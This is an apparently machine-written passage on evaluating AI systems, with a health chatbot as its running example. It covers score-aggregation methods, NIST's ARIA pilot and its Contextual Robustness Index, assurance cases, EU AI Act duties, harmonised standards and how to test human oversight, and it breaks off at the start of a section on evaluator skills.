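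The objection to indicators is most convincing when an organisation reduces its results to a single verdict. It is weaker when each group has a separate figure, because discussion would not have revealed that a chatbot works for 80% of one group and 50% of another. People still need to discuss whether that gap is acceptable and what to give up to close it. Evaluators can protect that discussion by agreeing on the groups, the indicator and the pass mark before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer whose chatbot recognises 80% of emergencies in one group and 65% in another can choose whichever calculation gives a pass.

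## Case reports of assessments that combine technical and ethical evidence

Thorough testing of a health chatbot gives a ministry many separate figures, such as the chatbot's accuracy, its error rates for each group of patients and the results of a privacy review. The ministry must still make a single decision about whether to offer the chatbot to patients, and how it combines the figures can change that decision even if nobody disputes them.

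Suppose experts have scored two chatbots from 0 to 100 on four properties.

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness | Privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 92 | 86 | 42 | 80 | 75 |
| Chatbot B | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 73 |

### Five ways to combine the findings

| Method | Result for the two chatbots | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist: has someone dealt with each property? | Both get four ticks | How well each chatbot did |
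| Weighted score: multiply each score by a weight and add them up | A leads by 75 to 73 with equal weights | Weaknesses that other strengths make up for |
| Minimum pass mark for each property, here 60 | Only B passes | How far each score is from the mark |
| Measurement tree: summarise the data in stages, by stated rules | Depends on the rules | The effect of the rules, if readers look only at the top figure |
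| Assurance case: argue from evidence that the system is acceptable | Depends on the argument for accepting a 42 | Evidence that the writers didn't look for |

A checklist helps assessors cover every topic. ATC's *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* describes a checklist that takes a risk assessor through the threats to every component of an AI system, from design to deployment. But a tick for fairness doesn't show whether the system scored 42 or 74. The compliance consultant Marks (2026) warns in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that completing a process isn't the same as understanding the evaluation.

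A weighted score uses the actual results, but someone has to choose the weights. If fairness counts for 40% and the other properties for 20% each, chatbot B leads 73.2 to 68.4. ATC has also built a chat agent that asks users how they would rank fairness, accuracy and robustness, and explains the technical terms with everyday examples. This gives users a say in the weights, although ATC acknowledges that people without technical training often struggle to understand the trade-offs.

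With a minimum pass mark, good accuracy can't make up for poor fairness. However, a score of 61 passes just as a 95 does, and with a margin of error of 5 points, the true score could easily be below the mark. The mark also needs a justification. If it were 40, both chatbots would pass, and the result wouldn't help the ministry choose between them.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes measurement trees, in which the data are at the bottom and each point above them summarises the points directly below. In one example, the data are two pairs of numbers, 1 and 3, and 2 and 2. If each summary is an average, both pairs score 2 and so does the whole tree. If each summary is a maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the tree scores 3. Because the same data can produce different top scores, a reader needs to know the summary rule to interpret them.

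Greenberg and colleagues also define when one tree as a whole ranks at or below another:

tree 1 ≤ tree 2 only if every point in tree 1 ≤ the matching point in tree 2

Both trees must have the same shape and use the same rules. By this definition, neither chatbot ranks above the other, because A is better on three properties and worse on fairness. This result is less misleading than a comparison of the top figures, which nearly always puts one chatbot ahead.

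An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The developers of chatbot A would have to explain why a fairness score of 42 is acceptable, or restrict the chatbot to uses where the problem doesn't arise. The method makes these reasons explicit, but the people who write the argument also choose the evidence, and they usually want the system approved.

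### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried out a measurement tree in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The report on the pilot, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, appeared in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and NIST tested them in three scenarios, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

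- TV Spoilers: the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information;
- Meal Planner: it had to respect a user's diet and preferences, as a stand-in for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias;
- Pathfinder: it had to plan a trip without inventing places or routes, as a stand-in for confident false statements.

NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses "test packets" to describe what counts as unsafe behaviour in each task. An application violated its guardrails if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so it couldn't pass by refusing every request.

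Harmless stand-ins for real risks let ordinary people take part in testing safely, but the results may not predict how a system behaves when the risks are real. A chatbot that doesn't reveal how a series ends could still reveal a patient's address. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) recognised this problem in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* and planned to check after each round of testing how well the scenarios represented the real risks.

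Each scenario had three levels of testing. In model testing, a script sent the application a fixed set of prompts. NIST (2025) lists three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. One was a question about how the travel plan would change if a friend used a wheelchair.

In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their guardrails. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did. They attacked three language models in September and October 2024. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom worked for the non-profit that ran the exercise, argue that such a varied group finds problems that a company's own testers miss. That is plausible, but people who volunteer to break chatbots aren't a representative sample of the public.

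In field testing, people used the applications as they normally would. They planned a meal or trip of their choice and stopped when they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire about, for example, how accurate and complete the information was and whether they would cook the recommended meal.

Seven trained annotators then assessed 508 dialogues from all three levels and produced 1,582 annotations. They weren't told which level a dialogue came from, though Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that an attack is often easy to recognise. The pilot used people as red teamers, ordinary users and raters, and kept their judgements separate before combining them.

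The pilot's score covered only one property, "validity and reliability", which is roughly how well an application does what its intended use requires. Schwartz and colleagues had planned to start with four properties, including safety and fairness, and eventually to cover ten. Although the Meal Planner scenario stood in for harmful bias, the published scores don't measure fairness. The pilot shows how to combine human judgements with technical tests, but it isn't yet a full ethical assessment.

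### How one application got its score

NIST's Contextual Robustness Index measures contextual robustness, which extends technical robustness to varied real-world settings and users' expectations. The index runs from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The table shows the results for Application B, an open-source language model in the TV Spoilers scenario.

| | Annotators | Users | Score for the level |
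|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2.29 | none | 2.29 |
| Red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 | 3.55 |
| Field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 | 4.29 |
| Total | | | 4.29 |

The score for each level is the average of the annotators' and users' figures, and the total is the highest of the three levels:

field testing = (3.58 + 5.00) / 2 = 4.29

total = maximum of 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29 = 4.29

Greenberg and colleagues confirm these rules, using the maximum at the top of the tree and averages below it, except that field testing also uses medians. Recalculating the published figures shows that the annotators' 3.58 is the mean of seven items and the users' 5.00 is the median of five.

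| What field testers were asked about | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 5.00 |
| Incomplete | 5.00 |
| Dissatisfying | 5.00 |
| Inaccurate | 1.67 |
| Revealed spoilers | 0.00 |

The mean of these five scores is 3.33. If NIST had used this mean, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, the total would have fallen to 3.55, and red teaming would have decided the result. The change would not have affected the totals of the other two applications for which NIST published scores.

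The 5.00 is also less alarming than it looks. Field testers rated helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction on seven-point scales, and if NIST converted the answers in equal steps, 5.00 is the midpoint, so Application B's total depends on users who were neither pleased nor displeased. If the typical answer to one of these three questions had been one step more favourable, the median would have dropped to 3.33 and red teaming would again have decided the total.

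The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, the risk the scenario was meant to test. The annotators gave it a much worse guardrail score in red teaming, 5.40, but this was only one of nine items in their average. A developer who saw only the total could try to make the application more pleasant to use without changing its guardrails. The full tree makes this mistake easier to avoid.

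Using the maximum makes sense when measuring risk, because a good result in scripted tests shouldn't cancel out a bad one with real users. But the highest of three equally noisy scores tends to be too high, like the best of a developer's many leaderboard entries. If the true risks are equal, it is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The maximum also doesn't reflect changes elsewhere in the tree, so Application B's red-teaming score could rise from 3.55 to 4.28 without affecting the total.

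The result for Application C, a meal planner, depended heavily on a small test. Its total of 6.30 came entirely from model testing, which used a script of eight prompts, while field testers' answers gave it a risk score of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble normal use. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. Across all three applications, the index used questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and annotations of 196 sessions.

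The annotation procedure also affected the averages. Schwartz and colleagues describe a design in which annotators labelled dialogues with a guardrail violation in every category, but checked the others only for usefulness. Labels about content quality therefore come mainly from dialogues with a violation. In field testing, the score for low-value information was 7.41 for one application and 7.42 for the other two. Including this item raises Application B's average annotator score in field testing from 2.95 to 3.58, even though the item hardly distinguishes the applications.

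After the testing, NIST also decided which questions belonged to validity and reliability. It intends to decide this while designing future evaluations, which would prevent anyone from choosing questions with the results in mind.

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each had a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores don't yet include any measure of uncertainty. The travel planner's score of 2.88 therefore doesn't show that it is safer than the meal planner. Developers can use the index to see where an application seems weak, but a ministry couldn't use these figures to choose a supplier.

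### Guardrail labels before and after calibration

The annotators' most important question was whether an application had violated its guardrails. NIST published their answers before and after a step called calibration.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| Question didn't apply after an earlier answer | 223 | none listed |

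These counts are of labels, not dialogues, since several annotators could judge the same dialogue. Among the clear answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. If a ministry accepted violations in up to 20% of dialogues, an application with these results would fail before calibration and pass afterwards.

According to the design document, annotators would regularly discuss difficult cases and settle disagreements by consensus in a formal review. If they couldn't agree, NIST would keep their answers separate rather than take a majority vote. In *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei also lists feedback and calibration as a step before a final quality check, and describes accounting for annotators' subjectivity as an aim of the process.

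A consensus review would explain much of the fall in the number of labels, because it merges two or three labels for the same dialogue into one. It doesn't by itself explain the lower share of violations. The annotators may have decided that many of the violations were false alarms, dialogues with violations may have had more labels to merge, or the review may have left out some disputed labels. The counts fit all three explanations and don't show how any individual label changed.

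The explanation matters because removing false alarms makes the result more accurate, while removing disputed cases makes it look more certain than it is. The 267 labels that remain can cover at most 53% of the 508 dialogues. A table showing how many labels changed from "yes" to "no", from "no" to "yes" and from "unable to determine" to either would largely settle the question. As with the psychiatrists who disagreed about boundaries, it would also help to know whether the annotators corrected mistakes or compromised on a difference in values.

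### What followed the pilot

The pilot has led NIST to change its methods. NIST plans to weight some questions more heavily than others and to measure uncertainty. Its list of publications includes a September 2026 planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. In August 2026, NIST also asked for comments on TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework that UMBC (2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing evaluations around an organisation's own risks and goals.

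There is less evidence about what happened to the applications. Greenberg and colleagues suggest improvements, such as stronger guardrails and more natural dialogue for Application B, but the suggestions alone don't show that developers made these changes. They also leave formal validation of the index to future work, so a lower score isn't yet evidence that an application will cause fewer problems after its release.

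NIST doesn't present the index as a seal of approval. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme. It quotes NIST official Mark Przybocki as saying that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. Application B's total is an example.

### From patients' rights to indicators

In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito link each ethical requirement to its own indicator instead of producing a single number. They take five requirements from the fundamental rights impact assessment, which EU law requires for some high-risk AI, and five from assessments that follow ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems. They then match these requirements with indicators in a table they call a metric-alignment matrix.

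The case report applies the matrix to an anonymised system that helps doctors make clinical decisions. The main text describes it as supporting emergency triage and warning of deterioration in patients with chronic conditions, but the completed rights assessment describes a system that estimates healthy people's risk of developing diabetes. These uses carry very different risks, because a late warning can cost a life in an emergency but may delay a change of diet for someone at risk of diabetes.

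The matrix makes it easy to see what an assessor would measure, and therefore what the indicators miss. The last column of this table lists criticisms of the indicators and is not part of the matrix.

| Requirement | Indicator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Median time between a recommendation and the doctor's recorded response | A doctor who approves everything unread gets an excellent score |
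| Ability to contest a decision | Share of recommendations with an adequate explanation | A patient may understand a decision and still have no way to challenge it |
| Consultation | Which groups took part, and in what balance | People may attend without having any influence |
| Continuous monitoring | Time between detecting a change in the data and responding to it | Changes that nobody detects don't count |

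The assessment found that doctors responded too slowly when the researchers simulated a very busy emergency service. The system explained common recommendations well but often failed to explain unusual ones, which doctors most need to question. In typical cases, it reduced the number of patients given too low a priority, but it became unreliable when data were missing. It was available as often as expected, though it recovered poorly from errors.

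De Santis and Esposito give no figures for these findings, including the response times and the limit that the doctors exceeded, so a reader can't tell whether the delay was ten seconds or ten minutes. Doctors could also ignore a recommendation without recording why. If ignored recommendations leave no response in the data, the median response time covers only the recommendations that doctors responded to.

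The rights assessment names privacy and non-discrimination as the main concerns, but the ten requirements in the matrix don't include comparing error rates between groups. De Santis and Esposito list suitable fairness measures elsewhere and plan regular audits for bias, but report no results. The system could therefore score well on every indicator in the matrix and still miss more illness in one group than in another.

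Doctors took part through workshops and demonstrations, and the assessors consulted the data protection officer. Patients could give consent and feedback in an app, although the main text criticises the lack of ways to include them. Focus groups with vulnerable communities and advice from legal and human rights experts were still only planned. The people most at risk of discrimination therefore had little influence on what the assessors measured.

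The assessment led to a conditional decision to pilot the system. De Santis and Esposito recommend that doctors record their reasons for overriding the system, and that the operator monitor fairness and changes in the data and define when to return to an earlier version. They also acknowledge that some safeguards conflict, because more detailed logging can slow the system and further delay the doctors' responses.

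The plan includes internal reviews every three months and external audits twice a year, but the paper reports no results from either. The paper shows that an assessor can trace a right to a measurement, but gives no evidence that patients were better protected afterwards.

### An inspection by experts from several fields

Z-Inspection is a method for assessing AI systems at any stage of development or use. It relies more on discussion than on indicators. Interoperable Europe presents it to public administrations as a way to apply the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

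The organisers first assemble a team from several fields, check for conflicts of interest and record which affected groups are missing from the team. The team then works through scenarios of how people would use the system. It identifies ethical problems and tensions, such as a gain in accuracy that requires more personal data, and links them to the seven requirements. Finally, it makes recommendations to the people responsible for the system.

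In 2021, Roberto Zicari and colleagues published an inspection of an AI system used in Copenhagen to analyse emergency calls and alert the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. The independent team included philosophers, social scientists and policymakers as well as technical, legal and medical experts.

The system is a good test of the method because the technical evidence was unusually strong. In 2019, Blomberg and colleagues reported that the model recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests in recorded calls, compared with 72.5% for dispatchers. They then ran a randomised trial on live calls that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they received an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

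A benchmark alone would have supported the system more strongly than the trial did. By the formula given earlier, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 6 percentage points or more, so it doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. But if the benefit to patients is uncertain, having software listen to every emergency call is harder to justify ethically.

The inspection produced non-binding recommendations. The trial had finished in 2019, before the inspection, so it couldn't show whether the recommendations improved anything. To find out, researchers would have to measure the dispatchers' decisions again after the operator made the changes, ideally with a comparison group.

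More recently, a team used Z-Inspection during the early design of XPRS, a tool that shows which genes contribute most to a person's estimated risk of a disease. Experts in ethics, law and human rights took part, and the team also tried out the Council of Europe's method for assessing effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessment produced ethical, legal and technical lessons. Developers can act on such lessons more easily at the design stage than when a system is already in use, but at that stage no patient outcomes are available to check whether the lessons were right.

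Discussion can uncover problems that no indicator covers, such as a group of patients nobody had thought to consult. Its weakness is reliability, because a different team might notice different problems or judge the same tension differently. Two teams could test this by inspecting the same system separately and comparing their findings, much as researchers check agreement between raters, though this would roughly double the cost.

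### Ethics assurance cases

Safety engineers have long used assurance cases to argue that a complex system, such as an aircraft, is acceptably safe for its intended use. They divide a main claim into smaller ones until each has direct evidence. Regulators or independent reviewers can then challenge any step.

In 2023, Zoe Porter and colleagues proposed a template that extends this approach to ethics. It covers benefits, harms, respect for people's autonomy and justice, with transparency in a supporting role. The claim about justice combines the others by considering how fairly the benefits, remaining risks and any limits on autonomy are shared among everyone affected. A large benefit for one group therefore can't simply offset a risk to another, as it could in a weighted score.

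Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with a hypothetical robotaxi service in a city centre. Passengers would gain most from it, while pedestrians would share the risk without having chosen it. The example changed no real system and had no outcome to check, so it is evidence that researchers can write an ethical argument in this form, but not that doing so leads to better decisions.

An assurance case for the health chatbot could include the following claims. The example is invented, but it uses kinds of evidence from earlier sections.

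| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot recognises emergencies | Written cases, each in several wordings | Missed emergencies in incident reports |
| Patients follow its advice | A randomised trial or staged release | Patients who stay at home after it tells them to go to hospital |
| No group bears much more of the risk | Miss rates for each group | Complaints from a group the tests left out |
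| Patients can choose not to use it | A telephone line with similar waiting times | Long waits for people who refuse the chatbot |

This structure makes some gaps in the evidence obvious. An excellent exam score supports only the claim about recognising emergencies, so a ministry with no other evidence would have three unsupported claims. The structure also keeps technical and ethical evidence in one argument.

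The structure can also create overconfidence. If the ministry is 90% sure of each of the four claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only 66% sure that all four are true. A diagram with evidence under every claim doesn't show this unless its writers state how confident they are in each part.

Writers can also leave out unfavourable evidence or rely on a weak study because it fills a gap. The column for evidence against each claim reduces this risk, particularly if a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approval fills it in. In the hospital case above, that reviewer could have asked why the system was ready for a pilot when doctors responded too slowly under pressure. The pilot's conditions were a partial answer, but the reviewer would also have needed to know how slow the responses were and what limit they exceeded.

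## What laws and standards require evaluators to show

An assurance case is voluntary, but EU law will soon require many developers to produce evidence. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. For the health chatbot, a software company would be the provider and the ministry the deployer. The Act sets out what each must be able to show. No one can yet tell from experience whether meeting these requirements protects patients, because the main duties don't apply until the end of 2027.

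### Which systems, and from when

These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency patient triage and credit scoring. High-risk systems also include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The chatbot could qualify on either ground, depending on what its provider says it is for.

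The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The main reason legislators gave for the delay was that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late.

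A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A chatbot launched at the end of 2026 could therefore run for more than three and a half years before anyone had to produce this evidence. A provider who replaces the model every few weeks might lose the exemption much sooner, but the Regulation doesn't define what counts as a significant change to a language model.

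### What the five duties call for

| Duty | What someone has to show | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9, provider) | The remaining risks are acceptable | Tests, then a judgement |
| Data (Article 10, provider) | The data suit the purpose and the people concerned | Technical checks and a judgement |
| Human oversight (Article 14, provider) | People can understand, override and stop the system | A study with people, though the article names none |
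| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15, provider) | All three reach an appropriate level and stay there | Technical tests, then a judgement |
| Effects on fundamental rights (Article 27, some deployers) | Who could suffer harm, and what the deployer would do about it | A written judgement |

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which sets out the risk management duty, requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, the same safeguard that fairness tests need. But the Act leaves the thresholds to the provider, who could decide in advance that recognising 60% of emergencies is enough. De Santis and Esposito note that the law contains no numerical limits, although it expects stricter thresholds where more is at stake. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and Article 9 doesn't give patients a part in that judgement. Testing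 in real-world conditions is optional.

The duty is also limited to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. If the ministry closed its telephone line because it had a chatbot, patients who can't type would suffer, but the ministry, not the company, would be responsible for that harm.

The law firm CMS lists criteria for data such as relevance and sufficient representativeness. A technical check can compare the ages of patients in the test data with those in the population, but someone still has to decide which characteristics matter. The 2026 amendments make it easier to compare ethnic groups, because they now let deployers as well as providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if synthetic or anonymised data won't do and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. The European Parliament and Council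 state that this permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the accuracy and robustness duty, which looks the most technical of the five. It requires providers to declare the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use, but doesn't specify whether to measure accuracy with or without users. In the medical trial described earlier, the models did far better on their own than the people who used them did. A provider could truthfully declare a model's own score, and a ministry could easily read it as a promise about results for patients.

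The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people, which a fixed set of questions can test only in part. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so the Act leaves open how to measure.

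The deployer carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of AI in credit and insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives healthcare, education and housing as examples of such services. A private employer who offered the chatbot to staff would not have to do an assessment. The ministry would not have to do one either if the chatbot were high-risk only because it is a medical device, since Article 27 covers only the uses in Annex III.

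The assessment has six parts:

- how the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often;
- which groups it is likely to affect;
- which specific harms they could suffer;
- how people will oversee it;
- what happens if harm occurs, including how to complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. None of the six parts requires a test or a conversation with a patient. De Santis and Esposito's proposed template is more demanding, because assessors must also state how severe, likely and reversible each harm is, and which groups they consulted. De Santis and Esposito criticise the legal assessment for lacking monitoring over the system's life. This is a little too harsh, since deployers must update the assessment when circumstances change.

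Since the amendments, deployers may copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment into this one. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment of personal data risks is unlikely to cover the fact that non-native speakers get worse advice.

### What harmonised standards do

Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" are too vague for an engineer to work from. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. They are voluntary, but a provider who follows them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standards cover. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

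The work is well behind schedule. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development. The published ones include EN 18286, a quality management standard that Digital Policy Alert records as adopted on 12 July 2026. Such a standard governs how a company organises its work, so following it doesn't show that a particular chatbot is safe.

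The standards that deal more directly with evaluation are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and a draft on trustworthiness both went out to national members for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists a publication date of 30 May 2027 for the trustworthiness standard. If it is published then, the Commission and providers will have about six months to review and apply it before the first duties start.

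To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if members supported it in the comment round. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under this exceptional measure, any comments from that round go into the next version. A patients' organisation that asked for tests with users might therefore get an answer only after companies had started applying the standard without those tests. CMS reports that several technical committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

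Hupont, De Moor and colleagues report that existing AI standards concentrate on technical robustness and risk management, and give little guidance on how to assess transparency, human oversight or reliability as users perceive it. They rely on a 2023 analysis that predates all the drafts above, so the finding describes what the committee started from and not necessarily what it will publish.

Sources differ on what the draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers. Its title, as given in a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), includes logging, transparency and human oversight, but the abstract that iTeh Standards publishes for the 2026 draft mentions only logging. Even if the full text covers oversight, it could require a stop button without explaining how to check whether anyone presses it in time.

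### Testing whether a person can oversee a system

Suppose nurses check the chatbot's advice before it reaches patients. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The left column of the table summarises them, and the right column gives example tests that do not come from the article.

| Overseers must be able to | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | Nurses predict which cases the chatbot gets wrong, then look for planted faults |
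| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Compare nurses' decisions after wrong advice with their decisions after no advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | Nurses explain what a recommendation means for the patient |
| Disregard or override the output | Count the wrong advice they correct and the right advice they spoil |
| Stop the system safely | A timed drill during a busy shift |

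Read together, two provisions favour a test with real overseers. The article opens by requiring that people can oversee the system effectively, and Article 9 requires testing to ensure compliance with every requirement in the same part of the Act. But no provision explicitly requires a test with real overseers. The list requires that overseers be "enabled" to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider could argue that a clear manual and an override button are enough. Until a standard or a court settles the question, providers will be tempted to adopt that reading because complying with it costs less.

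The central test does not take much time. Twenty nurses could each check 50 cases, for a total of 1,000, with the chatbot's advice wrong in 100 of them. At three minutes per case, each nurse would need two and a half hours. Suppose they correct 60% of the wrong advice and mistakenly change 5% of the right advice.

| | Less accurate chatbot | More accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice before the check | 100 | 50 |
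| Wrong advice the nurses miss | 40 | 20 |
| Right advice the nurses spoil | 45 | 48 |
| Wrong advice after the check | 85 | 68 |

With the less accurate chatbot, the nurses reduce the number of errors from 100 to 85. With the more accurate one, the same nurses, working just as well, raise it from 50 to 68. In general, checking reduces the number of errors only if:

chatbot's error rate > share of right advice spoiled / (share of right advice spoiled + share of wrong advice corrected)

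Here that is 5 / (5 + 60), or 7.7%. Whether oversight is effective therefore depends on both the nurses and the chatbot, and an update that improves the chatbot can make the oversight harmful. Counting errors also gives each one equal weight. If most of the errors the nurses correct are missed emergencies, and most of the advice they spoil is harmless, their work may be worthwhile even in the second column.

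Evaluators could measure how much the wrong advice misleads nurses by adding a comparison group that works without the chatbot. If that group decides correctly in 80% of the cases with planted errors, and nurses who have seen the wrong advice do so in 60%, over-reliance lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Hupont and colleagues suggest several measures of oversight. One is the intervention success rate, the share of interventions that improve the outcome. It would be 57% for the less accurate chatbot and 38% for the more accurate one. On its own, this rate is easy to game, because a nurse who intervenes only once, and correctly, scores 100%. They also propose asking overseers how easy it was to intervene. This would reveal a confusing screen, but such answers can be wrong, as they were for the software developers who felt faster with AI but worked more slowly.

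Planted errors also have a weakness, because they are far more common than real ones. Hupont and colleagues give an example from airport security, in which a face recognition system that is right 99% of the time screens 200 million passengers a year, four of whom are threats. It raises about two million false alarms, or half a million for each threat. A guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.999% of the time but would let every threat through. People who find an error in every tenth case during a test may not stay as alert when errors are that rare.

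The ministry could reduce this problem by occasionally planting an error in the nurses' normal work and intercepting it before it reached a patient. That would measure vigilance under ordinary conditions, but it would involve deceiving staff, who should at least know that such checks take place. AESIA lists a measure called "forced error" in its guide to human oversight, which suggests that regulators have considered something similar.

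The only rule in Article 14 that an inspector can check directly covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. It requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly accepted 40% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, 16% would get past both. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will share some mistakes, so the real figure would be higher. The law can also waive the rule for the police and border guards, who are among the most likely users of such systems.

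### Four voluntary routes

Organisations that fall outside the Act's scope or want to go further can use voluntary frameworks, which differ mainly in where they combine technical and ethical findings. The table applies four of them to the earlier finding that the chatbot misses 20% of emergencies described by native speakers and 35% of those described by non-native speakers.

| Route | Starting point | What happens to the finding |
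|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Questions about the seven EU requirements | Developers report it under fairness, and perhaps again under robustness |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Four functions: govern, map, measure and manage | A team measures it and ranks it among the other risks |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Effects on people and society | An assessor records who bears the harm, and how serious and likely it is |
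| IEEE 7000 | Values of the people concerned | Engineers turn it into a requirement, such as a gap of no more than 5 points |

ALTAI, the self-assessment list based on the 2019 guidelines, does the least to connect technical and ethical findings. It puts both in one document, but a developer can answer the robustness questions without looking at the fairness questions. It is also the easiest to start with, since it takes little more than a meeting of people who know the system.

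NIST's framework connects robustness and ethical principles through a shared process. As De Santis and Esposito describe it, an organisation identifies risks in their context, assesses them with numbers and judgements, acts on them and assigns responsibility. Fairness and privacy go through the same steps as robustness, so they compete for the same budget. An ethical problem that would otherwise have no funding may get some, or it may always rank below other risks.

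De Santis and Esposito contrast ISO/IEC 42005 with the AI Act, which classifies systems according to a list of uses. Under the standard, an organisation judges the risk from the circumstances, so it could find serious risks in a system whose use isn't on the list, but it could also persuade itself that there are none.

The closest link is in IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard for addressing ethical concerns during design. The design team asks the people concerned what they value, ranks the answers and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test. This sets a pass mark for fairness before the product exists. The timing doesn't suit the ministry, which would probably buy a finished chatbot, but it could still consult patients first and write the maximum gap into the contract.

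None of the four sets that maximum itself. Two organisations could follow the same framework carefully and accept gaps of 2 and 20 points.

### Paperwork and what others can do with it

The common criticism of all these documents is that they reward paperwork. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance aid, includes yes-or-no checks such as whether someone has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A chatbot that failed half of its robustness tests would still get a "yes" if someone had filed the report. Writing documents also takes time that staff could spend on testing, and this burden is heavier for small companies than for large ones. The amendments address this burden by letting smaller companies use simplified forms.

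Of the uses listed in Annex III, the EU AI Act provides for assessment by an independent body only for biometric systems. Providers of the other systems assess their own compliance, so few outsiders will read the result before the system is in use. This supports the complaint of professionals interviewed in Ireland and the UK that assessments depend too much on good faith.

Defenders reply that a written record gives other people something to contest. If the provider declares 92% accuracy and a hospital measures 80% with the same metric, the hospital can complain about a specific statement. Similarly, if a provider sets a threshold in advance and lowers it after a bad result, there is a record of the change. The amended Act also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that deal with discrimination, obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which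 must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

This reply is convincing where the documents contain figures and someone has the access and skill to check them. Patients and independent researchers don't have the access these public bodies have, and not every public body employs people who can tell a good test from a bad one. The right of access also covers only documents that exist under the Act. An equality body that asked how often nurses correct the chatbot's mistakes with non-native speakers might receive a user manual and a description of the override button, because Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to count those corrections.

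## Surveys and interviews on the skills evaluators lack

An equality body that obtains a provider's documents and a ministry that commissions its own evaluation of the health chatbot both need staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. Governments, employers and training organisations say such people are scarce. Much of their evidence is about AI jobs in general or comes from small groups of interviewees, so it supports some versions of the claim much better than others.

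### What the work requires

Evaluating the chatbot calls for six kinds of expertise.

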